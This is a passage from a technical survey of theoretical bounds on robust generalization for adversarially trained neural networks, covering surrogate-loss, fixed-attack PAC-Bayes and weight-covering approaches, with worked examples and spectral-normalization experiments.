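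Keeping the length fixed isolates the term $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, which doubles at each step, but it also makes each enlargement equivalent to doubling the radius. Suppose a linear classifier on the enlarged images gives the four copies of a pixel weights that sum to $2w_j$. Each copy has value $a/2$, so together they contribute $w_ja$ to the score, as a single weight $w_j$ would on the original image. The absolute values of the four weights sum to at least $2|w_j|$, with equality when the weights are equal. The best classifier on the enlarged images at radius $\varepsilon$ therefore has the same robust margins as the best classifier on the original images at radius $2\varepsilon$. The same $\varepsilon$ is a stronger attack on the enlarged images because they are half as bright. The result confirms that the gap depends on $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ relative to the length of the images, but it does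 not isolate an effect of dimension itself.

Chu built on this design and found the opposite, a larger gap at dimension 196 than at 3,136. The experiments again used 1,000 MNIST images, ten runs and dimensions of 196, 784 and 3,136. The model had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The attack took a single gradient step in the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm and then clipped pixel values to $[0, 1]$. Making the network wider or deeper did not sharply increase the gap either.

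Chu does not specify how the images were resized, which matters more than any other difference between the two designs. The clipping suggests ordinary resizing, because Yin and colleagues' patch rule turns four white pixels into one pixel of value 2, which clipping would halve. Ordinary resizing preserves pixel brightness, so an image with 3,136 pixels has about four times the $\ell_2$ norm of one with 196. An $\ell_2$ attack of fixed radius is then four times weaker relative to the image, and a one-step $\ell_1$ attack, which changes a single pixel, is weaker still. For these two norms, the linear formula predicts a relatively smaller adversarial term at the higher dimension. For $\ell_\infty$ it predicts no relative change, so a larger gap at 196 would need another cause, such as the detail a digit loses at $14\times14$ pixels or the larger share of a smaller image that a fixed-size convolutional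 filter covers.

Chu instead attributes the result to the factor $n^{-1/d}$ in the alternative bound. With 1,000 examples, this factor rises slightly with the dimension, from 0.965 at $d=196$ to 0.998 at $d=3136$, so it cannot explain why the gap fell.

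## Networks with a replaced loss or a fixed attack (2018–2021)

The worst margin of a linear classifier has a formula, but none is known for networks with even one hidden layer. Finding their worst margin requires minimizing a function that can have many local minima. Between 2018 and 2021, theorists mostly avoided this problem. Some replaced the worst-case loss with an upper bound that is easier to analyse. Others studied the loss caused by one fixed attack, which is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so neither approach bounds the robust generalization gap itself. One result from these years covers the true worst-case loss, but it applies only to networks with one hidden layer and contains a factor that grows with the number of weights.

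### A separate perturbation for every path

Khim and Loh obtained a larger loss by giving the adversary more freedom than it really has. Take a network with one output, one hidden layer and an image with label $+1$, so that the adversary wants to lower the output. All hidden units receive the same perturbed image. A change that lowers a unit with a positive output weight may also lower a unit with a negative output weight, which partly cancels the damage. Khim and Loh's "tree transformation" removes this conflict by allowing a different perturbation for each unit. The adversary can then lower every unit with a positive output weight and raise every unit with a negative one. Each unit's input is linear in the image, so the formula for linear classifiers gives the size of the change:

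$$Tf(x,+1)=\sum_j u_j\,\phi\big(w_j\cdot x-\mathrm{sgn}(u_j)\,\varepsilon\|w_j\|_{s^*}\big),$$

where $w_j$ contains the incoming weights of unit $j$, $u_j$ is its output weight and $\|\cdot\|_{s^*}$ is the dual of the attack norm.

For example, suppose two units both compute $\phi(x)$ and have output weights 2 and −1, so the network computes $f(x)=\phi(x)$. At $x=1$ with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the true worst score is 0.9. The transformed network lowers the first unit to 0.9 and raises the second to 1.1, which gives $2(0.9)-1.1=0.7$.

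In a deeper network, the same step repeats from the last layer down to the first. The adversary gets a separate perturbation for every path from the first hidden layer to the output, and the paths drawn side by side form a tree. A network with two hidden layers of 500 units each has 250,000 paths, and Khim and Loh judged the transformation impractical to compute for large networks. However, the shift at the start of a path depends only on the first-layer unit and on whether the product of the later weights is positive or negative. Computing a lower and an upper value for each unit, layer by layer, therefore gives the same result with 2,000 numbers instead of 250,000. Practitioners call this calculation interval bound propagation.

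The complexity bound for the transformed networks looks like the linear one. Let $a_i$ limit the largest row sum of absolute values in $W_i$, let $F_1$ limit the Frobenius norm of $W_1$, and let $M_*$ limit the dual norm of each row of $W_1$. Then

$$\mathfrak R_S(T\mathcal F)\le\Big(\prod_{i=2}^L a_i\Big)\big(BF_1+\varepsilon M_*\big)\,\frac{\sqrt{2(L-1)\ln 2}+1}{\sqrt n}.$$

The proof removes one layer at a time. Each removal multiplies the bound by that layer's $a_i$. It also doubles a quantity inside a logarithm, so the depth enters only through $\sqrt{L-1}$. A single first-layer unit remains at the end. Its clean part contributes $BF_1$ and the adversary contributes $\varepsilon M_*$, as in the linear case.

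These row sums can be much larger than spectral norms. A $512\times512$ orthogonal matrix whose entries are all $\pm1/\sqrt{512}$ has spectral norm 1 but row sums of about 22.6. Three such layers raise the bound by a factor of about 11,600, whereas a product of spectral norms would not change. With $K$ classes, Khim and Loh transform each score separately, and the multiplier on the complexity rises from 2 to $8K/\gamma$.

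They also rewrote the training term for the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers. The transformed training loss is at most the clean training loss plus

$$\varepsilon M_*\prod_{i=2}^L a_i$$

times the average slope of the loss at the transformed scores. The slope is close to zero for examples that the transformed network classifies confidently, so the extra term is small for a network that resists even this stronger adversary.

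### A semidefinite relaxation for one hidden layer

Yin and colleagues used a different upper bound, which Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had proposed earlier in 2018 as a certified defence. The bound applies to $\ell_\infty$ attacks on ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

If no pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the lead of class $k$ over the true class $y$ can grow by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest $\ell_1$ norm of its gradient. In a ReLU network that gradient depends on the image only through the set of active units:

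$$\nabla=\sum_j t_jv_jw_j,\qquad t_j\in\{0,1\},$$

where $v_j$ is the difference between unit $j$'s output weights for the two classes, and $t_j=1$ if the unit is active. With 500 units there are $2^{500}$ patterns to check. Semidefinite relaxation replaces this search with an optimization over matrices that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and whose optimum is at least as large.

Some of the patterns may never occur. In the two-unit example above, both units always switch on together. A pattern with only the first unit active would have slope 2, so this method cannot guarantee a score above $1-0.1\cdot2=0.8$, although the true worst score is 0.9.

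Yin and colleagues take the largest optimum over all classes and both signs, call it $q(W)$, and define the surrogate loss

$$\hat\ell(f(x),y)=\ell_\gamma\Big(m(f(x),y)-\frac\varepsilon2\,q(W)\Big).$$

The subtracted amount depends on the weights but not on the image. The surrogate therefore lowers every margin by the same amount, just as an attack on a two-class linear classifier does, and the same calculation bounds its complexity. Let $b_1$ limit the sum of the absolute values of all first-layer weights, and let $b_2$ limit $\|W_2^\top\|_{2,1}$. The result is

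$$\mathfrak R_S(\hat\ell_{\mathcal F})\le\frac1\gamma\Big(C_{\text{clean}}+\frac{2\varepsilon b_1b_2}{\sqrt n}\Big),$$

where $C_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean complexity bound of Bartlett and colleagues for two layers.

The input dimension does not appear explicitly, but $b_1$ can grow with it. Suppose 500 hidden units each have a weight vector of length 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels. Each vector has an $\ell_1$ norm of 28, so $b_1=14{,}000$. With ten output rows of length 1, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 60,000 examples, the adversarial term is about $114/\gamma$, which is below 1 only if the margin threshold $\gamma$ exceeds 114.

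### Why a surrogate gives a ceiling but no gap

Write $R^{\mathrm s}$ and $R^{\mathrm s}_n$ for the surrogate's expected loss and its average training loss, and $C$ for the complexity and confidence terms. The surrogate is never smaller than the worst-case loss, so with high probability

$$\tilde R(f)\le R^{\mathrm s}(f)\le R^{\mathrm s}_n(f)+C.$$

This is a valid ceiling on the worst-case loss on new data. It can be valuable when training has made $R_n^{\mathrm s}$ small, because it then guarantees robustness against every attack within the radius. Subtracting the worst-case training loss gives

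$$\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\le C+\big(R^{\mathrm s}_n(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\big).$$

The bracket measures how far the surrogate overestimates the worst-case loss on the training set. The theorems don't limit it.

For example, the CIFAR-10 network from the introduction has a robust error of about 4% in training and 53% in testing. If the surrogate's training loss were 0.90 and $C$ were 0.05, the theorem would give a correct bound of 95% on the robust test error. It would also show that the surrogate's loss rises by at most 5 points from training to test data. The robust error can still rise by 49 points, because the 5-point limit applies only to the surrogate. A surrogate that always equals 1 has no generalization gap, but it is useless because it only bounds the test error by 100%.

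Awasthi and colleagues objected in 2020 that bounds for the surrogates may not give meaningful bounds for the original loss. The distinction between surrogate and original loss is easy to miss in Khim and Loh, because their corollary for networks states that the robust risk equals the risk of the transformed network. Their proof shows only that the robust risk is at most the transformed network's risk.

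### Fixing the attack

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, kept the network unchanged and restricted the adversary. They proved PAC-Bayes bounds for three attacks that practitioners use in training, all with changes measured in Euclidean length:

- The fast gradient method (FGM) takes one step of length $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the loss gradient.
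- The projected gradient method (PGM) is a form of the PGD attack, with $r$ steps of size $\eta$.
- Wasserstein risk minimization (WRM) has no fixed radius. It maximizes the loss minus a penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|x'-x\|^2$ on the change.

Let $L_0^{\mathrm{fgm}}$ be the error rate on new data under FGM, and let $\hat L_\gamma^{\mathrm{fgm}}$ be the share of attacked training examples with margin at most $\gamma$. The FGM bound is

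$$L_0^{\mathrm{fgm}}(f)\le\hat L_\gamma^{\mathrm{fgm}}(f)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\,P^2A^2\sum_i\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|^2}+L\ln\frac{Ln\ln M}\delta}{\gamma^2n}}\right),$$

$$P=\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|,\qquad G=\sum_{i=1}^L\prod_{j=1}^i\|W_j\|,\qquad A=1+\frac\varepsilon\kappa\,PG.$$

The constant $M$ limits how far each layer's spectral norm may be from the geometric mean of the layers' spectral norms. The constant $\kappa$ is an assumed lower bound on the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input. Without an attack, $\varepsilon=0$ and $A=1$, and the formula essentially reduces to the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues. The attack therefore increases the bound mainly through the factor $A$.

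### How weight noise moves the attack

The PAC-Bayes argument adds noise $U_i$ to each weight matrix and requires the scores to stay nearly constant. Under attack, the noise also changes the perturbation. Farnia and colleagues follow its effect through four steps:

1. Noise changes the input gradient. The gradient is a product of the weight matrices and the slopes of the activation functions. The noise alters the matrices directly, and it alters the slopes by changing the values that enter each unit. The slopes must vary smoothly for this effect to be small, so the theorem covers smooth activations such as tanh and ELU but excludes ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1.
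2. FGM rescales the gradient to length $\varepsilon$. If two gradients $z_1,z_2$ have length at least $\kappa$, the rescaled vectors differ by at most $(2\varepsilon/\kappa)\|z_1-z_2\|$. This is where $\kappa$ enters.
3. The two steps together limit the movement of the attack $\delta_w(x)$:

$$\|\delta_{w+u}(x)-\delta_w(x)\|\le\frac{2e^2\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,P\sum_{i=1}^L\left[\frac{\|U_i\|}{\|W_i\|}+\|x\|\Big(\prod_{j\le i}\|W_j\|\Big)\sum_{j\le i}\frac{\|U_j\|}{\|W_j\|}\right].$$

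4. The scores change for two reasons. The noisy and the original network differ at the same attacked image, which the ordinary estimate covers with $B+\varepsilon$ in place of $B$. The original network also receives a different attacked image, which changes its scores by at most $P$ times the movement of the attack.

The noise has to shrink by roughly a factor of $A$ to keep the total change below $\gamma/4$. The divergence from the prior then grows like $A^2$, and the bound grows like $A$ because it depends on the square root of the divergence. As $\kappa$ goes to 0, $A$ grows like $1/\kappa$, so the bound goes to infinity.

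The divergence reflects a real property of the attack, which can move far when a small gradient changes slightly. If noise turns the gradient $(\kappa,0)$ into $(-\kappa,0)$, the gradient moves by only $2\kappa$, but the attack moves by $2\varepsilon$, from one side of the ball to the other. The attack made the same jump in the one-weight model, but the worst-case scores stayed close together. The proof does not use this closeness and instead multiplies the attack's movement by the largest possible sensitivity of the network, even where the network is nearly flat. Xiao, Sun and Luo removed $\kappa$ from the analysis in 2023.

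### How restrictive the gradient assumption is

The minimum $\kappa$ has to hold for every network in the class, every label and every input within $\varepsilon$ of the possible data. Farnia and colleagues plotted gradient lengths for spectrally normalized AlexNets and concluded that the assumption seemed to hold, but they checked only the training images, not the points between and around them.

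The assumption also becomes harder to satisfy as the network fits its training data more confidently. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the true label. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.999, this gradient has length at most 0.0014 and the input gradient at most $0.0014P$, so $\kappa$ must be small.

The factor $A$ is large even with the best possible $\kappa$. The theorem assumes that the loss changes no faster than the scores, so the input gradient has norm at most $P$. Therefore $\kappa\le P$ and $A\ge1+\varepsilon G$. Suppose a network has five layers, each with spectral norm 1.6, the limit that Farnia and colleagues selected for AlexNet, and $\varepsilon=2.44$, their CIFAR-10 radius. Then $P\approx10.5$ and $G\approx25.3$, so $A$ is at least 63. It is about 650 if $\kappa=1$ and about 44,000 if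 $\kappa=0.0014P$.

For PGM, small changes accumulate from step to step. The factor becomes

$$A=1+\frac\eta\kappa\,PG\,(1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{r-1}),\qquad \rho=\frac{2\eta}\kappa PG.$$

The sum stays bounded for any number of attack steps if $\rho<1$, but grows exponentially with the number of steps if $\rho>1$. The experiments used 15 steps of size $2\varepsilon/15\approx0.33$. With these settings, $\rho$ is at least 16 in the five-layer example and $A$ exceeds $10^{17}$. The bound is finite and valid for such a network, but too large to be informative.

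WRM avoids $\kappa$ because of its penalty. If $\lambda$ exceeds $PG$, an upper bound on how fast the input gradient can change, the attack's objective has a single peak that moves smoothly with the weights. The factor then simplifies to $A=\lambda/(\lambda-PG)$, and $P/\lambda$, the farthest the attack can move an input, replaces the fixed radius $\varepsilon$ in $B+\varepsilon$. However, the CIFAR-10 experiments used a $\lambda$ of about 0.1, and at that value a five-layer network with equal spectral norms satisfies $\lambda > PG$ only if those norms are below about 0.6.

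Gao and Wang (2021), in *Theoretical Investigation of Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks*, used a similar assumption in a covering argument. As in the PAC-Bayes proof, a lower limit on the gradient ensures that networks with similar weights face similar attacks. The theory again depends on excluding points where the gradient nearly vanishes.

These theorems compare training and test performance under the same attack, whereas the surrogate bounds do not compare training and test performance under the worst-case loss. But the attack may not find the worst perturbation, so a network can have a low FGM error on new data and still have a high worst-case error. Single-step training is known to produce networks that resist single-step attacks but fail against iterative ones. Yin and colleagues therefore called this setting, where the learner knows the attack algorithm,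 a weaker notion than their own.

### The true loss with one hidden layer

Awasthi and colleagues returned to the actual worst-case loss. They considered networks with a single output, $h$ hidden units and an activation such as ReLU that never increases distances. Let each hidden unit satisfy $\|w_j\|_p\le W$, let the absolute output weights sum to at most $\Lambda$, and let the adversary have radius $\varepsilon$ in $\ell_s$. Then

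$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\le\frac{\Lambda W\max(1,d^{\,1-1/s-1/p})\,(\max_i\|x_i\|_s+\varepsilon)}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\sqrt{d(h+1)\ln36}\Big).$$

The factor $\max(1,d^{1-1/s-1/p})$ also appears in the linear theory, and the right choice of weight norm still removes it. The last bracket remains in every case. It is close to the square root of the number of weights, so the bound grows with network size, a dependence that norm-based bounds were meant to avoid.

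Suppose a network with 512 hidden units separates odd from even MNIST digits under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.3, and its hidden weights are limited in $\ell_1$. The last bracket is then about 1,200, and with 60,000 images the whole bound is $6.4\,\Lambda W$. Pixel values are at most 1, so no margin can exceed $\Lambda W$. The bound is therefore vacuous for every network in the class once it is divided by the margin threshold. Even if every image had the largest possible margin, a non-vacuous bound would require about 10 million images.

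Awasthi and colleagues called the dependence on width "problematic" and tried to replace it with a quantity that depends on the data. They first described the worst perturbation more closely. If every image is at least as long as $\varepsilon$, some worst perturbation uses the full radius. For attack norms strictly between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, it is determined by which hidden units end up active, inactive or exactly at zero. A given network thus sorts the training images into groups that share the same pattern. Their second bound replaces the last bracket by

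$$C_S\sqrt{\Pi_S},$$

where $\Pi_S$ is the largest number of groups that any network in the class creates and $C_S$ is the number of different groupings that the class can create.

Under further assumptions, they expect $\Pi_S$ to be at most $h^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. This exponent grows as the attack gets weaker, even though the bound should then approach the clean one. The factor $C_S$ is a more serious obstacle. A single unit can divide 100 linearly independent images into two groups in $2^{99}$ ways, and a sufficiently small attack does not prevent this. Because $C_S$ multiplies the bound directly, the theorem removes the explicit dimension but does not give a useful number. It also excludes the $\ell_\infty$ attack, which most experiments use.

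### Spectral normalization as a regularizer

The bounds of Farnia and colleagues suggest a simple intervention, to keep the spectral norms small during adversarial training. After each update they replace a layer's matrix by

$$W_{\mathrm{SN}}=\frac{W}{\max(1,\|W\|/\beta)}.$$

Any layer whose norm exceeds the chosen limit $\beta$ shrinks until its norm equals $\beta$, and the other layers stay the same.

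Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of a weight matrix $W$ by repeatedly multiplying a vector by $W$, rescaling it to length 1, multiplying by $W^\top$ and rescaling again. The vector turns towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. Because the weights change little in one training step, one iteration per step is enough if each step starts from the previous step's vector.

A convolutional layer applies a small set of weights, the kernel, at many positions of an image, so one pixel can affect several outputs and the layer's spectral norm can exceed the kernel's. An earlier method from work on image generation normalized only the kernel. In an AlexNet whose two kernels had spectral norm 1.60, the complete layers had norms of 7.72 and 7.45. Farnia and colleagues instead run the power iteration on the whole layer. With PGM training, this raised validation accuracy to 60%, from 55%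 with the kernel method.

They tested 42 combinations of data set, network and training method. The data were CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The networks included AlexNet, Inception, a ResNet and fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers of 512 units. The main attacks had an $\ell_2$ radius equal to 5% of the average input length, and some runs used $\ell_\infty$ attacks. For each combination they chose $\beta$ from four to six values on 500 validation images, and they used no other regularization. The results for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 are typical of the larger networks:

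| Training and test attack | Training accuracy, before → after | Test accuracy, before → after | Gap in points, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% → 100% | 79% → 79% | 21 → 21 |
| FGM, $\ell_2$ | 98% → 93% | 54% → 63% | 44 → 30 |
| FGM, $\ell_\infty$ | 100% → 67% | 51% → 56% | 49 → 11 |
| PGM, $\ell_2$ | 99% → 92% | 50% → 62% | 49 → 30 |
| PGM, $\ell_\infty$ | 99% → 86% | 44% → 54% | 55 → 32 |
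| WRM | 100% → 76% | 61% → 65% | 39 → 11 |

Farnia and colleagues report test gains of 9 points for FGM and 11 for PGM, both with $\ell_2$ attacks, and 4 points for WRM, although the rounded accuracies for PGM differ by 12 points.

Reported test accuracy rose in 31 of the 42 combinations and stayed the same in the other 11. It never fell, partly because training without normalization was one of the options. The largest gain was 17 points, for the fully connected network with two hidden layers under WRM. Gains on MNIST were mostly small because test accuracy there was already high.

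The gap sometimes shrank with little gain in robustness. For FGM with $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 33 points of the 38-point reduction came from lower training accuracy. The results for Inception and the ResNet under $\ell_2$ PGM are stronger evidence for the regularizer, because both networks still fitted all the attacked training images after normalization and their test accuracy rose by 5 and 6 points.

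Farnia and colleagues also compared methods for AlexNet under PGM. Validation accuracy was 48% without regularization, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalization, 55% with weight decay and 60% with spectral normalization. They used a single setting for dropout and for weight decay but tuned $\beta$, so some of spectral normalization's advantage may come from tuning. Spectral normalization increased training time modestly in this case, from 2,917 to 3,077 seconds.

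Normalization also limited memorization. Without it, AlexNet could fit randomly assigned labels under all three attacks, only slightly more slowly than with no attack. With normalization and a suitable $\beta$, the network had trouble fitting random labels but performed as well or better on the true ones.

These experiments support small spectral norms as a practical aim, but they are weak evidence for the bound that motivated them. The same intervention would follow from any theory in which a network's sensitivity to its input harms generalization. Normalization also tightened the bounds far more than it reduced the gaps. For FGM and PGM, the bounds tightened by a factor of about $10^5$, while the $\ell_2$ gaps in the table fell by a third or slightly more. In ordinary training, the bound tightened about a hundredfold and the gap stayed at 21 points. Finally, the theorem does not cover the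 ReLU networks in the experiments, although AlexNet with the smooth ELU activation gained a similar 8 points under both FGM and PGM.

The accuracies depend on the attacks available at the time. The table reports each network's accuracy against the attack method used to train it, with 15 steps for PGM. Farnia and colleagues also tested AlexNet against all three methods at several strengths, and networks with both normalization and adversarial training were more robust than networks with either alone. But all three methods follow the gradient of the loss, and AutoAttack did not appear until 2020. A stronger attack would lower the accuracies with and without normalization, possibly by different amounts, so the gains from normalization could be smaller or larger than those in the table.

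## Covering the worst-case loss of deep networks (2022)

Until 2022, the published norm-based bounds for the true worst-case loss covered networks with at most one hidden layer. Two groups then proved bounds for networks of any depth. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft presented theirs in July 2022, in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*. Xiao and colleagues posted theirs as a preprint in November 2022, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published a revised version in June 2026. Each group describes its result as the first for deep networks. The publication dates do not establish which came first, because Mustafa and colleagues already cite a 2021 manuscript by the other group.

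Both proofs use the same elementary inequality about maxima. Xiao and colleagues combine it with a cover of the weights, and Mustafa and colleagues with a cover of the perturbations.

### Why peeling off layers fails

For ordinary inputs, one established method bounds the Rademacher complexity of a deep network by removing one layer at a time. Let $g(x)$ be the vector of outputs of the last hidden layer. If the network has a single output, $W_L$ is a single row, and

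$$\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_iW_L\,g(x_i)=W_L\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i)\le\|W_L\|\,\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i)\Big\|_2 .$$

The last layer is now a multiplicative factor, leaving a problem with $L-1$ layers on the same inputs. Repeating the step removes the remaining layers one at a time.

Under attack, each $x_i$ becomes a worst-case input $x_i^*$. One can still write $W_L$ in front of the sum, but the worst-case inputs inside it still depend on $W_L$, so the remaining sum is not the adversarial problem for $L-1$ layers. The layer-by-layer cover fails for the same reason.

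For example, suppose two hidden units compute $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(2x)$, and the input is $x=1$ with a positive label and $\varepsilon=0.1$. With output weights $(1,1)$, the network computes $3x$ near this input, so the adversary lowers the input to 0.9. With output weights $(1,-1)$, it computes $-x$, so the adversary raises the input to 1.1. The worst-case input therefore depends on the output weights, even when the first layer is the same. Khim and Loh's tree transformation avoided this problem by letting each unit have its own perturbation, but this changes the loss.

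### One shared input for two networks

Xiao and colleagues found a way to compare two networks under attack without knowing the worst input of either. Let $f$ and $f'$ be two networks and $(x,y)$ an example. Their lemma, written here for a general loss, is that some input $\bar x$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ satisfies

$$\big|\tilde\ell(f(x),y)-\tilde\ell(f'(x),y)\big|\le\big|\ell(f(\bar x),y)-\ell(f'(\bar x),y)\big| .$$

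The left side compares two worst-case losses, which the networks may reach at different inputs, while the right side compares two ordinary losses at the same input.

The proof takes a few lines. The allowed ball is closed and bounded and the loss is continuous, so each network has a worst input. Call them $x^*(f)$ and $x^*(f')$. Suppose first that $f$ has the larger worst-case loss, and set $\bar x=x^*(f)$. The worst-case loss of $f'$ is at least its loss at $\bar x$, because $\bar x$ is one of the inputs the adversary could have chosen against $f'$. Therefore

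$$\tilde\ell(f(x),y)-\tilde\ell(f'(x),y)=\ell(f(\bar x),y)-\tilde\ell(f'(x),y)\le\ell(f(\bar x),y)-\ell(f'(\bar x),y).$$

The left side is nonnegative, so we can take absolute values of both sides. If $f'$ has the larger worst-case loss, the same argument works with $\bar x=x^*(f')$ and the two networks swapped. This completes the proof.

Xiao and colleagues call $\bar x$ an intermediate adversarial example. It depends on the pair of networks, so it is not a fixed training point, but this doesn't matter as long as both networks receive it. The lemma uses no property of neural networks beyond continuity and needs no formula for the attack.

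Xiao and colleagues illustrate the idea with a linear function of one variable, $f(x)=wx$. In the one-weight model from the introduction, the worst score is 0.009 for $w=0.01$, at the input 0.9, and −0.011 for $w'=-0.01$, at the input 1.1, a difference of 0.020. Because the adversary lowers the score, the shared input is 1.1, the worst input for the network with the lower worst score. The ordinary scores there are 0.011 and −0.011, which differ by 0.022, at least 0.020 as the lemma requires. The input 0.9 would not have worked, since the scores there differ by only 0.018.

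This is enough to cover all linear functions with $|w|\le M$ on inputs with $|x|\le B$. If two weights differ by at most $\eta$, their scores differ by at most $\eta(B+\varepsilon)$ at any input the adversary can reach, so by the lemma their worst scores do too. To cover the worst scores to within $\zeta$, it suffices to take about

$$\frac{M(B+\varepsilon)}{\zeta}$$

evenly spaced weights. With $M=B=1$ and $\zeta=0.1$, that is 10 weights without an attack and 11 with $\varepsilon=0.1$. The adversarial example can still jump from one end of the interval to the other when $w$ changes sign, but the jump no longer enters the calculation.

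### From a cover of the weights to a bound

The same plan works for a deep network. Bartlett and colleagues built their cover from each layer's outputs on the training set, which change when an adversary perturbs the inputs. A cover of the weight matrices does not depend on the inputs, so it works for any input the adversary might choose.

Consider networks with one output and weight matrices that satisfy $\|W_i\|_F\le M_i$. Suppose that the attack has $\ell_2$ radius $\varepsilon$ and that inputs have Euclidean norm at most $B$. Let $T$ be the number of weights, and let

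$$D=(B+\varepsilon)\prod_{i=1}^LM_i ,$$

which is the largest score any of these networks can produce on a perturbed input. The derivation has four steps.

1. Cover each layer. The possible matrices for layer $i$ form a ball of radius $M_i$ in a space with one dimension per weight. If the layer has $T_i$ weights, then $(3M_i/\eta_i)^{T_i}$ smaller balls of radius $\eta_i$ are enough to cover it. Replace each $W_i$ by the nearest centre $C_i$, so that $\|W_i-C_i\|_F\le\eta_i$. Call the original network $f$ and the one built from the centres $f'$.

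2. Swap the layers one at a time. The lemma supplies a single input $\bar x$ at which to compare $f$ with $f'$. Replace $W_1$ by $C_1$, then $W_2$ by $C_2$, and so on, always evaluating at $\bar x$. When layer $i$ changes, the vector that enters it has length at most $(B+\varepsilon)\prod_{j<i}M_j$. The swap changes the layer's output by at most $\eta_i$ times that length, and the later layers can enlarge the change by at most $\prod_{j>i}M_j$. One swap therefore moves the score by at most $D\eta_i/M_i$.

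3. Add the errors. Choosing $\eta_i=M_i\zeta/(LD)$ makes each of the $L$ swaps cost at most $\zeta/L$, for a total of at most $\zeta$. The lemma carries this over to the worst margins. Multiplying the numbers of centres for all layers gives

$$\ln\mathcal N(\tilde{\mathcal F},\zeta)\le T\ln\frac{3LD}\zeta ,$$

where $\zeta$ is the largest error on any example.

4. Apply Dudley's integral. An error of at most $\zeta$ on each of $n$ examples has Euclidean length at most $\zeta\sqrt n$. After this rescaling, with the smallest scale sent to zero, the integral gives

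$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\le\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_0^D\sqrt{T\ln\frac{3LD}\zeta}\;d\zeta\le\frac{12\,D\sqrt{T(1+\ln 3L)}}{\sqrt n}.$$

The last step uses Jensen's inequality, because the average of $\ln(3LD/\zeta)$ over the interval from 0 to $D$ is $1+\ln 3L$.

A network of depth $L$ and width $h$ has at most $Lh^2$ weights. Inserting this gives the form in which Xiao and colleagues state their main result:

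$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\le O\left(\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{L\ln L}\,\prod_{i=1}^LM_i}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

Multiplying the previous bound by $1/\gamma$, the slope of the ramp, gives a bound for the worst-case ramp loss. Since $\gamma$ is the same for every example, the standard theorem limits the robust generalization gap to twice this bound plus the small confidence term.

The argument extends easily to $K$ classes because the lemma applies directly to the loss. If the vector of scores changes by at most $\zeta$ in Euclidean norm, the margin changes by at most $\sqrt2\,\zeta$. The number of classes otherwise affects the bound only through the extra weights in the last layer, so this argument avoids the factor $K^{3/2}$ that Yin and colleagues obtained for linear classifiers.

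Setting $\varepsilon=0$ in the derivation gives a bound for ordinary learning. With the weights and the margin threshold fixed, the attack increases this bound only by the factor $(B+\varepsilon)/B$, because the inner maximum adds nothing beyond the effect of longer inputs. So the formula can account for a much larger gap under attack only if adversarial training produces larger norms or smaller margins. The paper investigates this in its experiments.

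### Attacks in other norms

The theorem of Xiao and colleagues covers attacks in any $\ell_p$ norm with $p\ge1$. They then measure the inputs in the norm of the attack, so that $\|x_i\|_p\le B$ and every perturbed input has $\ell_p$ norm at most $B+\varepsilon$. The weight matrices still act on Euclidean lengths, and converting from one norm to the other multiplies the bound by

$$\max\big(1,\,d^{\,1/2-1/p}\big).$$

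The factor is 1 for $p\le2$ and $\sqrt d$ for an $\ell_\infty$ attack, which is about 55 on CIFAR-10.

This $\sqrt d$ multiplies $B$ as well as $\varepsilon$, so it stays in the formula even without an attack ($\varepsilon=0$). If the images are measured in Euclidean length from the start, step 2 works with $B+\varepsilon\sqrt d$ and the clean part needs no conversion. For CIFAR-10 images of typical length 30, this sum is 31.7, whereas bounding the pixel values by 1 and then converting gives 57.2.

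Input dimension also enters through the width $h$, which is the largest dimension of any layer, including the input, so $h\ge d$ in the stated result. In the sharper form, the factor $\sqrt T$ is still at least $\sqrt{d h_1}$, where $h_1$ is the number of units in the first hidden layer. Under an $\ell_2$ attack the conversion factor is 1, but this dependence on $d$ remains.

### Frobenius norms and spectral norms

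The published theorem limits the Frobenius norm of each matrix, but the proof also works with a limit on the spectral norm. Step 2 needs only the spectral-norm limit, and in step 1 the number of small balls needed to cover a large one is the same in every norm. One can therefore limit $\|W_i\|$ instead of $\|W_i\|_F$, cover each spectral-norm ball with smaller spectral-norm balls, and leave the remaining steps unchanged. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), by Xiao and other co-authors, restates the bound in this form.

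The spectral version is never larger, because $\|W\|\le\|W\|_F$, and it can be much smaller. For an orthogonal $500\times500$ matrix, the spectral norm is 1 and the Frobenius norm is about 22.4. For five such layers, the product of Frobenius norms is about 5.6 million times the product of spectral norms.

With spectral norms, the result resembles the clean bound of Bartlett and colleagues, except that $h\sqrt{L\ln L}$ replaces the correction factor built from (2,1) norms. That correction factor can be smaller when the matrices are structured, while the new one depends only on width and depth. In the introduction's example of five layers of width 500 with $\|W_i\|_F^2/\|W_i\|^2=10$, the clean bound is about 3.5 and the weight-space cover gives about 6.3, both before constants and logarithms. For orthogonal matrices, the weight-space cover gives the smaller bound, because the correction factor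 of Bartlett and colleagues is then $L^{3/2}h$, which is larger by a factor of $L$ up to logarithms.

### A lower bound without the width

Xiao and colleagues accompany the theorem with a lower bound. A small construction shows which parts of the upper bound no proof can remove.

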